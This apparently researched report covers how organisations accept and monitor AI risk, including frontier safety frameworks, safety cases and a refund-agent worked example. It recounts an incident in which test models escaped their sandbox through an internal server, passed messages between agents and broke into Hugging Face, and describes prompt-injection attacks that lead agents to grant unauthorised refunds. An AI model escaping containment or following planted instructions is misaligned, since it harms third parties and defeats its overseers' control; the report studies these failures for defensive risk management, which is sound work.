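Twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

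To show that its remaining risk is acceptable, a developer needs a risk tolerance, which combines how bad a harm is with how likely it is. It also needs a capability threshold that triggers extra safeguards, a measure of how well those safeguards must work, and an argument that safeguards that work that well will keep the risk within the tolerance.

Stelling and colleagues found gaps at every step. All twelve companies scored below 25% on setting a tolerance, and none combined severity with probability. xAI came closer than most by naming a level of harm, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but it gave no probability. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training.)

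None of the companies fully showed that its thresholds keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest on this criterion, at 50%, partly because it explained how a thief could use a stolen model and matched its security levels to that danger. OpenAI and Meta scored 25%, and half of the companies scored 10% or less.

The scores measure companies' documents, and their practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card even though its framework promised to share test results. The ranking also depends on what the assessors count. Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came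 third. The finding about missing tolerances is more solid than the ranking, because anyone can check a framework for a probability.

### What changed in 2026

Some of these scores are now out of date. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed, and OpenAI changed its approach several times during the year.

OpenAI's old framework faced its first test in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3 Codex (Fortune, 2026). The dispute was partly about whether the model was autonomous enough to need an extra safeguard under OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the rules did not look ambiguous to him. California can fine a developer up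 to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that is hard to enforce if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed the threshold.

In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and began rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* the first model it judged to have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards during the development of a model at that level, even if the company does not plan to release it.

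OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, introduced outside assessors who work inside the company. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine how well OpenAI's models are aligned and whether its safeguards and monitoring work. Stelling and colleagues had found that outside checks on safeguards were rare and mostly optional across the industry, a weakness that this programme addresses. The assessors may find a fault that OpenAI's staff missed, but under the *Preparedness Framework* OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the advice of its own safety group.

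OpenAI also began to use safety cases. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases as part of the company's process, along with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

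### Safety cases

A safety case lays out the reasons for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting, with evidence for each reason. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other industries, including aerospace and car making, have since adopted it. A short one for the mailbox might look like this:

```
CLAIM: Hostile emails will leak no more than one address a year.

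ARGUMENT 1: A misled model cannot obtain another customer's address,
            because ordinary code limits the order lookup.
   Evidence:   direct tests of the lookup with many kinds of request
   Assumption: the mail server rejects forged senders

ARGUMENT 2: Any leaks that do occur will be rare enough.
   Evidence:   299 unseen hostile emails, no leaks
   Assumption: no more than 100 hostile emails arrive in a year

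WHAT WOULD DEFEAT THE CLAIM: a new data source, a forged sender who
            gets through, or far more hostile emails than expected
```

The residual-risk record contains most of the same facts, but the safety case also gives reasons why those facts support the claim, which a reviewer can challenge. For example, a reviewer could accept all the test results and still reject the second argument, because nobody has shown that only 100 hostile emails will arrive.

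Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI safety researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. These researchers have mostly used safety cases to argue that an existing model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing dangerous. In safety-critical industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and keep it up to date until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because its designers made careful decisions throughout its development, and bird-strike testing is only one of many checks. For an AI developer, the equivalent decisions include whether to remove material about weapons from the training data and whether to choose a more capable design if it makes the model's reasoning harder for people to follow.

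A safety case written at the end of development can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected to safety cases for a similar reason and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. OpenAI's September proposal partly addresses their complaint because it would apply during training.

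It is less clear how much AI developers can borrow from aviation. Aircraft engineers work with established standards and parts whose behaviour they understand. Feakins and colleagues concede that many of the quantitative methods may work poorly for AI models, and that the AI field has no agreed standards from which to derive safety requirements. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

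A safety case also needs a limit on acceptable risk. In the example from Feakins and colleagues, the top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, with no probability attached. They recognise that even a tiny chance of human extinction might count as an infinite loss, and suggest ALARP as a solution. But if the loss is infinite, no finite cost can be disproportionate to it, so under ALARP the developer could never stop adding safeguards. The developer has to put a finite value on the loss, set a maximum probability, or decide not to build the system.

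### Limited, justified and open to revision

*Acceptable Misalignment*, from October 2026, proposes a way to decide when the remaining risk from autonomous robots is acceptable. It starts from the claim that nobody can fully align such a robot with human values. People disagree about who should choose the values and which ones matter most, the values change over time, and engineers may be unable to build all of their complexity into a machine. Some incidents will therefore happen however hard the developers try, and even a closely aligned robot may do something that society finds unacceptable. On this view, the remaining risk is acceptable only if it meets three conditions:

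- It is limited. Developers have reduced and contained the risk as far as reasonably possible. They have considered how likely and how severe the harm is, but also how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are, whether anyone can undo it, and whether small harms could build up.
- It is justified. The organisation can defend its decision in public, including who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation.
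- It is open to revision. People can reassess the risk when conditions change. The paper's example is playground equipment that was safe until hotter summers made it burn children.

The second condition adds most to the five tests. The mailbox could pass a fixed tolerance, a cost-benefit calculation and ALARP, and still expose people who have only ever received a present from the company. They get none of the benefit, nobody asked them, and they may not know the company has their address. The paper draws on a distinction between risks people put up with and risks that are ethically acceptable, since people may put up with a risk only because they lack information or alternatives. The company could warn these people, promise to pay for the harm from a leak, and let them remove their addresses.

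The first condition is no more precise than ALARP, because people can also disagree about what "as far as reasonably possible" means. Being able to revise a decision also does little to help the first person who suffers an irreversible harm, such as having their address leaked. The proposal is a philosophical argument that nobody has yet tried out, and it leaves open how well it would apply to less physical systems, such as those built on language models. A risk owner can still use the conditions as questions to ask after seeing the numbers.

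### How comparisons let standards drift

Some developers' frameworks allow a weaker standard when a competitor behaves worse. Stelling and colleagues found such clauses in the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the version they assessed, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if a rival had already built an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the overall risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also covers cases where a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

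There is a reasonable case for considering marginal risk, the amount that one more system adds to the existing danger. If anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, a developer that restricts its own model may inconvenience honest users and barely slow an attacker. A rule that ignored marginal risk could also let the least careful company take over the market.

This reasoning causes problems when every developer uses it. If each company allows itself 10% more risk than its least careful rival, the accepted risk more than doubles after eight such steps, although no company ever makes a large change. Small contributions also add up. If each of twelve developers independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 11%, even though each can truthfully say that its own share is small.

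A marginal comparison is safest with a fixed ceiling that competitors' behaviour can't raise. The developer should also publish its estimate of the total risk next to the marginal one, and show that attackers could use the rival system instead. The mail-order company can follow the same rule by keeping its limit at one leaked address a year, even if its competitors' assistants start leaking five. Raising that limit would need the same signature as the original acceptance.

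## Keeping an acceptance valid as the system changes

On 1 December 2026, the mail-order company's chief executive accepts the risk of an address leak until 1 June 2027, subject to the conditions in the record. The decision is based on tests of one configuration: the supplier's October model, version 14 of the instructions, the order lookup, and a tips file that only staff can edit. By February, the company may be running a quite different configuration under the same acceptance.

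### How each change weakens the evidence

| Change | Evidence it undermines | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | The 299 hostile emails without a leak, and the testers' ten-day attack | Direct tests of the lookup limit, which is ordinary code |
| A developer rewords the instructions | The same two tests, though usually less | Direct tests of the lookup limit |
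| Someone connects the courier's delivery records | The argument that a misled assistant can't obtain another customer's address | The lookup limit still works, but an attacker can go round it |
| Customers begin to send attachments or write in French | The assumption that the test emails resemble real ones | Results for English emails without attachments |
| Attackers find better wordings | The 1% bound on leaks per hostile email | Tests of the lookup limit, unless the new attacks target it |
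| Hostile emails rise from 100 to 300 a year | The estimate of at most one leak a year, which becomes three | The 1% bound per email |

In the cases in the last three rows, nobody edits the system, so a change log would have no entry for them. Growth also weakens controls that depend on people. A clerk who checks refused lookups carefully when there are two a day may skim them when there are 20.

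The supplier can change the model without the company doing anything. The company should therefore ask for a fixed version and for notice before the supplier retires it. ETSI recommends that developers offer versioned interfaces and preview access, which would let the company test a new model before switching to it.

### Fixed dates and ongoing authorisation

US federal agencies used to reauthorise each system every three years, or sooner after a significant change. That schedule suits a system that stays much the same between reviews or changes in a few large, obvious steps. If the mailbox's developers edit the instructions every fortnight, they will make about 78 edits in three years, and perhaps none of them will look significant.

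*Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) explains NIST's alternative. The authorising official first approves the system after a complete review of its controls. If the agency also has a programme that monitors every control, the official can issue a new authorisation without an end date. The official then reviews new monitoring results at set intervals, for example weekly for a high-impact system and monthly for a low-impact one, and confirms or withdraws the approval each time. For moderate- and high-impact systems, the people who produce or analyse those results must be independent of the people who build and run the system.

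Some events call for an immediate review, including news of a threat, a rise in the number of weaknesses, a significant change to the system, and the arrival of a new authorising official. If an event raises the risk above the agency's tolerance, the official may order a full reauthorisation.

Ongoing authorisation copes with frequent change only if the agency's monitoring shows whether each control still works. A script can check every hour that the lookup limit is on, but no setting shows whether the model has become easier to mislead. The guidance also predates language models. Dempsey and colleagues give new operating systems, hardware and network services as examples of significant changes, and a reworded prompt resembles none of these. Agencies write their own definition of a significant change, so they can include changes to prompts, models and tools.

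The company has to keep testing the model to monitor it. It could send 140 different hostile emails a week to a copy of the assistant that holds only invented orders, and count how often the model requests somebody else's order. At the 2% rate from the original test, it would expect about three such requests a week. An alarm triggered by seven or more requests in a week would go off by chance about once every ten months, if the outcomes for different emails are independent. If the rate tripled to 6%, the alarm would go off in about three weeks out of four. The company should keep the set of emails fixed, so that a change in the count reflects a change in the assistant. It still needs human testers to look for new attacks, which a fixed set doesn't cover.

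### Evidence with an expiry date and declared dependencies

The mailbox's record requires the chief executive to reconsider the risk whenever the model, instructions, tools or data sources change. Taken literally, that rule applies even when a developer corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions. People tend to ignore rules like that after a month or two.

Srivastava proposes a finer rule. For each piece of evidence, the organisation records the exact configuration tested, the test conditions, the date, an owner, a date for review and, optionally, a date on which the evidence expires. It also lists the components on which the evidence depends, and marks each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, the effect on the evidence depends on the dependency and on the size of the change:

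| Size of the change | If the dependency is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the organisation can't use the evidence for new decisions until it repeats the test, although the existing acceptance can rely on it until a stated deadline. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports any decision, including an existing acceptance. When evidence is marked "retest" or "invalid", whoever accepted the risk must reconsider any acceptance that depends on it.

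The mailbox's test with 299 emails depends on the model. A minor model update would require a retest, and a major one would leave the company with no support for its 1% bound. The direct tests of the lookup limit don't depend on the model, so they would remain valid after either update. The company would therefore have less to retest, and the chief executive would know which half of the argument still holds.

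The table is only as reliable as the list of dependencies. The courier's records were not part of the assistant when the company tested it, so nobody could have named them as a dependency. Yet the claim that no stranger can obtain an address depends on the assistant having no second source of addresses such as these records. The company can declare the whole list of tools a critical dependency, so that any addition counts as a change to it. As a safeguard, Srivastava requires a retest after any change larger than a patch for evidence with no declared dependencies.

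Attacks can improve without any component changing, so the expiry date has to cover that case. Under Srivastava's rules, an acceptance can't outlast the evidence it depends on. If the testers finished their ten-day attack on 20 November and the company lets that evidence expire after 90 days, the acceptance has to end by 18 February instead of on 1 June. Srivastava also suggests 90 days as the longest authorisation for severe risks where the harm may come before anyone notices, a description that fits a leaked address well. He offers all these periods as illustrations for organisations to adjust and has no data to support them.

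Srivastava admits that his rules don't account for many small changes adding up. If each of 20 edits to the instructions made hostile emails 5% more likely to mislead the model than before, the rate would rise from 2% to about 5.3%, but a reviewer who compared each version with the previous one would probably approve every edit. Srivastava tells organisations to set their own limit on cumulative change. One workable rule is to compare the current instructions with version 14, which the company tested, and treat the whole difference as a single change. The company could also retest after every tenth edit, however small the edits are.

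Nobody knows yet how much work it takes to keep such records for dozens of systems. ETSI takes a simpler approach, recommending that developers treat a major update to an AI system as a new version of the model and test its security again. This needs no list of dependencies, but the standard doesn't define "major" and the provision doesn't cover smaller updates. Two firmer ETSI provisions partly fill this gap. Developers and operators must rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, and they must address the security risks that arise whenever someone adds or changes a setting. Connecting the courier's records would therefore require a fresh look at the threats even if everyone agreed the change was minor.

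### What to watch, and who can stop the system

Srivastava distinguishes a monitor from a mere metric. A monitor has a link to a particular claim and a particular harm, a threshold, an owner, and evidence that the owner will find out before the harm happens. The number of emails the assistant answers each day is a metric until somebody says what follows if it doubles. For the mailbox, the company might use these:

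| Signal | Who watches | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger receives a customer's address | Privacy officer | One case | The assistant stops, and the chief executive decides again |
| The lookup limit or sender authentication is off | A script, every hour | Any failure | The script stops the assistant |
| Refused lookups from one sender | Ordinary code | Five in an hour | The code stops the assistant and calls the clerk |
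| Refused lookups traced to hostile emails | Clerk | Three in 12 months | The chief executive decides again |
| Weekly test with 140 hostile emails | Named developer | Seven requests for somebody else's order | The company repeats the full test |
| Emails of an untested kind, such as those with attachments | Helen Brandt | More than a handful a week | Staff answer them until the company has tested that kind |
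| A new chief executive takes over | Company secretary | The first day | The new chief executive reads the record and signs or refuses |

The clerk on duty needs the power to switch the assistant off without asking anyone. With the costs used earlier, the assistant saves about $250 a day and a leak costs $32,000, so stopping it for a day is worthwhile if there is more than about a 0.8% chance that this prevents a leak. Most justified stops will turn out to have been unnecessary, and if a manager criticises the clerk for the first one, the clerk may not stop the assistant again. Restarting it means accepting the risk again, so that decision belongs to the chief executive or someone the chief executive has named in advance.

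A quick alarm is no use if nobody acts on it. Srivastava breaks down the share of failures that an organisation contains:

share contained = P(detected) × P(acted on in time, given detection) × P(contained, given timely action)

Each probability is conditional on the previous step, so the formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent. Suppose the company detects 90% of attacks and can contain 95% of those it acts on in time. The clerk looks at refused lookups once every working day, so an attacker who starts on a Friday evening has the whole weekend. As a result, the company acts in time on only 30% of the attacks it detects, and it contains about 26% of all attacks. If the automatic cut-off raised that 30% to 90%, the company would contain about 77%. Improving the detection rate from 90% to 100% without the cut-off would barely help.

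### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards, so it relied heavily on isolation to prevent harm. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The models had no direct internet access and could get software only through an internal server.

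The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to their test. OpenAI had treated the server as part of the barrier isolating the models, although the models could send requests to it and it could connect to the internet.

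OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident, which lists several earlier signs of trouble:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that agents were leaving messages for one another and had reached the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the cyber tests, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them.
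- On 5 July, after the software server had failed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the routes they had found, and let the tests resume on 7 July.
- On 8 July, the agents reached the internet again.

OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after a further alert. A day later it linked them to the break-in that Hugging Face had already made public.

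OpenAI should have reopened the decision to run these tests after the discovery of 5 July. It showed that models in the sandbox could take control of a machine outside it, which contradicted the assumption that made reduced safeguards tolerable. The responders repaired the flaws they knew about, but OpenAI kept relying on the assumption. In fairness, the people on call on 27 June saw signs of an attack during a test of attacking skills, which must have seemed fairly normal. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand at the time what the messages between agents meant.

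OpenAI calls the models' behaviour an outlier caused by a rare combination of events, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. *The model may not be your biggest risk* (Lorica, 2026) puts more weight on decisions about architecture and configuration, because the isolation was weaker than assumed in the test. There were three warnings in six weeks, which fits Lorica's reading better. But nearly all the detail comes from OpenAI, which also asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models behaved.

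OpenAI also writes in the report that gaps in protections often appear through "the combination of several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks". This is the accumulation problem that Srivastava leaves open. OpenAI addresses it by regularly having its own models attack its research environment, which tests the whole configuration as it stands that day, whether or not anyone logged the changes.

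### The halt and review measures OpenAI described in November

On 18 November, OpenAI set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains models in development without an internet connection. If its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Nine days earlier, the company had announced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. OpenAI's 18 November account also describes reviews before staff use and before release, which give somebody a fixed occasion to ask whether the evidence behind an earlier risk acceptance still applies.

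Being able to halt the tests in 35 seconds would have made little difference in July, because the delay was in deciding to stop them. The tests ran for 22 days between the alert of 27 June and the order to stop, apart from a short break in early July.

An earlier change deals with that delay more directly. Under the plan in OpenAI's technical report, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the tests continued because nobody had shown that they were dangerous. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and on a clearer statement of who may pause, isolate and restart a system. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the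 models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate comes from applying the new monitoring to an incident OpenAI had already studied, so it is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would detect a new one.

### How acceptance turns into habit

Procedures like these can stay in force on paper after people have stopped thinking about them. The mail-order company's exception for the missing address check is due to end on 31 January, but the developers are busy, so the chief executive extends it to the end of February, and then to the end of March. By the third extension, the chief executive signs the form in ten seconds, without reconsidering the risk.

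An auditor can spot this by comparing the renewals. If the reasons are the same word for word, and the March form still cites tests of version 14 when the assistant is running version 22, nobody has reconsidered anything. The auditor can also ask the chief executive what has changed since the last signature, because something almost always has in a system like this one.

People can read near misses in two ways. Each time the lookup refuses a request that a hostile email prompted, the control has worked and the model has failed. Six refusals in six attempts are weak evidence that the control is reliable, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a control that fails as often as 39% of the time. They are much better evidence that attackers have found the mailbox.

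The auditor should look for near misses that led to no change. Srivastava requires every failure or near miss to lead to at least one change in how the organisation evaluates the system, such as a new test or the withdrawal of old evidence. The auditor can pick five refused lookups from the log and ask to see what the company did about each. If the number of near misses has doubled since December and the likelihood in the record hasn't changed, the company is treating near misses as evidence that the system is safe.

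Alerts can lose their owner without anyone deciding it. If the clerk who checks refused lookups moves to another department, the alerts may keep arriving in a shared inbox that everyone assumes someone else is reading. OpenAI's warning to the Australian government went unnoticed in much the same way. Alerts also go unread when there are too many of them, and Srivastava would pass the problem to someone more senior as soon as there are more than the reviewers can read.

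If the records show an alert assigned to a team rather than a person, or a long list of alerts that someone closed in the same minute, this suggests that alerts aren't being handled properly. A drill is more reliable than checking the records. The auditor arranges for a harmless test email to trigger five refused lookups on a Saturday night, then measures how long a named person takes to respond and checks whether that person knows how to switch the assistant off.

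## Worked case: a refund agent, from first tests to a limited pilot

Srivastava demonstrates his proposed method, R-BED, on a customer-support agent that can pay refunds. The agent resembles the mail-order company's assistant, except that a stranger who misleads it can get money as well as other people's details. Srivastava invented the agent and all its test results for teaching, so the example can't show how a real agent would behave, whether its limits are sensible, or whether R-BED catches more weaknesses than another method would. He proposes seven studies to test R-BED, but nobody has run any of them. The example is still useful because it covers every step from a threat to a decision, with numbers that anyone can recalculate.

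### What the agent may do, and what the company claims about it

The agent answers questions about company policy and looks up the current customer's account. After authenticated approval, it can also start a refund up to a fixed limit. It must never pay a refund above that limit, access another customer's account, or call a tool because of an instruction in retrieved text.

Srivastava lists the possible harms before testing. An unauthorised refund would cost money, though the company might recover some of it. A wrong refund or refusal could create legal duties to notify people. Showing one customer's data to another is irreversible, so R-BED classes it as "high-consequence" and applies stricter rules to it, however good the controls are. The refund policy could also harm customers even if the agent follows it perfectly.

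The company then makes four claims and decides in advance what would count against each:

| Claim | Limit |
|---|---|
| A note that the agent retrieves cannot override the refund policy | No violations |
| A check on the company's server rejects refunds above the limit, whatever the model outputs | Upper bound on failures of at most 10% |
| No unauthorised refund goes through | No violations, whatever the business benefit |
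| The agent reveals account data only to the customer it belongs to | Upper bound on failures of at most 10% |

Srivastava chose a 10% limit for a small pilot in which people still approve refunds, and he says a general release would need a far lower one.

### The first tests

Testers plant a hostile note in each of 20 scenarios, and in three of them the agent requests a refund above the limit. Its reply to the customer can look normal, so a company that graded only replies could miss the problem.

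The invented 15% is plausible. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested real models in simulated customer-service systems. In one attack, the case notes and order record contained fake approvals from managers. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro granted $325 of store credit, although company guidelines it could look up set a cap of $100. Claude Opus 4.6 refused. Across the paper's tests of financial fraud through planted text, attacks succeeded 11.8% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 41.2% against Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have released stronger models since, but a cap that exists only in the guidelines still depends on the model to enforce it.

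R-BED gives each claim one of four statuses:

- **Supported (bounded)** means that adequate evidence backs the claim, but only for the versions, users, period and conditions in the test.
- **Refuted** means that the evidence shows a violation.
- **Unresolved** means that the evidence is too weak to decide.
- **Not applicable** means that somebody has given a written reason why the claim doesn't matter for this system.

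The company claimed that a note cannot override the policy. The testers found three cases in which one did, and a single case is enough to refute the claim.

To test the server's check, the team bypasses the model and sends 25 over-limit refund requests to a sandbox copy of the payment system. None completes, but 25 attempts are too few to settle the claim, because the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.7%, above the 10% limit.

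Srivastava takes this bound from a two-sided 95% interval, which is stricter than the one-sided formula in the mailbox example. The one-sided bound would be 11.3%, which is also above the limit. Another 11 clean attempts would have brought the stricter bound within the limit, but the claim would have stayed unresolved because the team also hadn't tested how quickly anyone would notice a bad refund.

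The claim that no unauthorised refund goes through is unresolved too, because nobody has results from anything like real use.

### A check outside the model, and an independent retest

The company keeps the agent in the sandbox and adds an authorisation service on its own server, which enforces the refund limit in ordinary code. R-BED recognises four levels of assurance for a control like this, and each level includes the ones before it:

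| Level | What the company has shown |
|---|---|
| L0, present | The control exists and is on record |
| L1, designed | A review has found that it works outside the model, leaves the model no way round it, and fails safely |
| L2, observed | Tests under difficult conditions meet thresholds that the company set beforehand |
| L3, verified | An independent party has verified the test evidence |

A control that misses its threshold stays at L1, however many tests the team has run. A control that the company relies on to prevent a high-consequence harm must reach L2, and Srivastava expects L3.

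R-BED grades the testers' independence separately, on a scale of four. The lowest grade is for a team that tests its own work, as in the 25 forced refunds. The next three are for a separate team under the same management, an independent function with its own reporting line, and an outside party with no commercial stake in the result. A reviewer from an independent function, the third grade, carries out the retest.

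Hostile notes still make the agent request over-limit refunds, but none of 60 forced refunds completes. None of 60 forced attempts to see another customer's data succeeds either. The upper bound on each success rate is 6.0%, below the 10% limit, so both claims are now supported. Staff intervene in time in all ten monitoring drills, but the lower bound on their success rate is only 69%, and Srivastava sets no threshold for it.

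These results don't show that the new service made any difference. No forced refund completed either before or after the company added it. Srivastava doesn't explain what stopped the first 25. The company could find out by sending the same requests through the sandbox with the service switched on and then off.

### Why the agent gets only a pilot

R-BED allows five decisions. The company can deploy the system, restrict it to stated conditions, escalate the decision to someone more senior, remediate a fault and retest, or stop. Eight rules determine whether it may deploy or restrict:

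| Rule | Requirement | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A named person authorises the system until a stated date | The authorisation ends on day 30 |
| 2 | The record lists events that cancel the authorisation, and the monitoring that would detect them | Met |
| 3 | The company may not deploy with a refuted material claim or an unsupported prohibition, and sets thresholds before testing | Blocks deployment |
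| 4 | The company may not deploy while a claim about a high-consequence harm is unresolved | The retest supports the claim about account data |
| 5 | A restricted launch has a stated scope, size, length and population. If a claim about a high-consequence harm is refuted or unresolved, a tested control outside the model must also prevent that harm | 5% of tickets, with both server checks switched on |
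| 6 | A control counts only if there is evidence that it works | The two tests with 60 attempts |
| 7 | For high-consequence harms, the builders can't be the only testers, the approver owns neither the evaluation nor the business, and the record cites specialist security and privacy assessments | An independent reviewer and a separate approver |
| 8 | Remaining risk has an upper bound or an explicit statement that no estimate exists | One of each |

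The third rule blocks deployment because nobody has shown that unauthorised refunds don't go through in real use. The company may still run a restricted pilot. Limiting it to 5% of tickets exposes fewer customers, but only the server checks stop a hostile note from causing a payment.

Read literally, the third rule also blocks deployment because the company's first claim is still refuted. The retest confirmed that notes can mislead the agent, and later tests are unlikely to show otherwise because, as David C argued, a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Srivastava mentions only the missing evidence about unauthorised refunds and the risk owner's approval as conditions for a wider launch. To satisfy the third rule, the company would have to replace the refuted claim with one about consequences, such as "a note cannot cause an over-limit refund to complete". That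 claim is better, but rewriting a failed claim is also an easy way to pass a test, so the record should keep the original claim and its result next to the new one.

The agent must not issue unauthorised refunds, but no number of authorised ones can prove that it never will. Srivastava doesn't say how much evidence would be enough, so the company should decide that before the pilot starts.

### The acceptance, written out

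| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Restricted pilot on 5% of support tickets for 30 days |
| Controls relied on | The authorisation service blocks over-limit refunds. A second server check limits every account query to the logged-in customer. |
| Bounded risk | An over-limit refund gets past the service in at most 6.0% of forced attempts |
| Risk with no estimate | Harm from the refund policy when the agent follows it correctly, because no outcome data exist |
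| Insurance | Transfers part of the cost of payment fraud, with no reduction in harm |
| Monitoring | A daily report compares attempted refunds with completed ones, and staff hold a weekly drill |
| Cancelled by | A completed over-limit refund; a new version of the model, a tool or the authorisation service; or a failed drill |

The entry with no estimate matters because the policy might deny refunds to people who deserve them, and no test of whether the agent follows the policy would reveal this.

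Srivastava keeps insurance separate from measures that reduce harm because insurance changes who pays. If a thief gets a $2,000 refund and the insurer covers $1,500, the company loses only $500, but the thief still has $2,000 and the next attack is just as likely to work. A payment to the company does nothing for a customer whose data has leaked. If insurance counted as reducing harm, the company could switch off the authorisation service, buy a larger policy, and report the same remaining risk.

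### What a bound of 6% permits

The approver needs to know what 6% means when people keep trying. If every forced attempt independently succeeded 6% of the time, the results would be:

| Forced attempts | Expected over-limit refunds | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 46% |
| 50 | 3 | 95% |
| 100 | 6 | 99.8% |

A forced attempt starts after the model has already requested an over-limit refund, but most hostile notes don't lead to that request. In the first tests, 15% did, with a 95% interval from 3.2% to 37.9%. Multiplying the top of that interval by the 6% for forced attempts gives a cautious estimate of about 2.3% per hostile note.

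Srivastava gives no ticket volume, so this estimate uses the mail-order company's 600 emails a day. A 30-day pilot on 5% of them would cover 900 tickets. If 1% contained a hostile note, the company could expect about 0.2 over-limit refunds during the pilot. Under the same assumptions, a full launch would lead to about four a month. The test results are therefore consistent with both a fairly safe pilot and a full launch that regularly loses money.

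The 5% limit also doesn't cap the number of attacks. If the company assigns tickets at random, a thief who sends 200 can expect about ten to reach the agent. Hostile text is fairly common elsewhere. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) counts 30,552 distinct prompt injections found in real use of web-browsing agents between September 2025 and September 2026, though this is weak evidence of how many would reach a refund desk.

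A steady 6% failure rate is also an odd way to describe ordinary code, because the service either has a flaw or doesn't. For example, it might check each payment against the limit but not the total of several payments for one order. A thief who discovers this could succeed every time until somebody fixes it. If the service has no flaw, the number of attempts doesn't matter. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) takes this view of software and considers the probability that it contains no faults at all. The approver should therefore ask how many different kinds of request the testers tried.

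The daily refund limit gives less protection than it seems to, because the authorisation service that enforces it also enforces the agent's other limit. A fault in that service could remove both at once.

### Fraud below the limit

A refund can be fraudulent without exceeding any limit. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026) reports on a man in China who used AI to fake photos of rotten durians and other expensive fruit. He claimed more than 100 refunds worth over 16,000 yuan in total and resold the undamaged fruit, and a court convicted him of fraud. His claims averaged roughly 160 yuan each, so a service that checked only the amount would probably have approved them all.

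Chen and colleagues found that financial fraud was the only type of abuse in which some customer-service agents obeyed openly malicious requests. GPT-5.4 did so 25% of the time. They suggest this happens because an agent uses the same tool for legitimate and fraudulent refunds.

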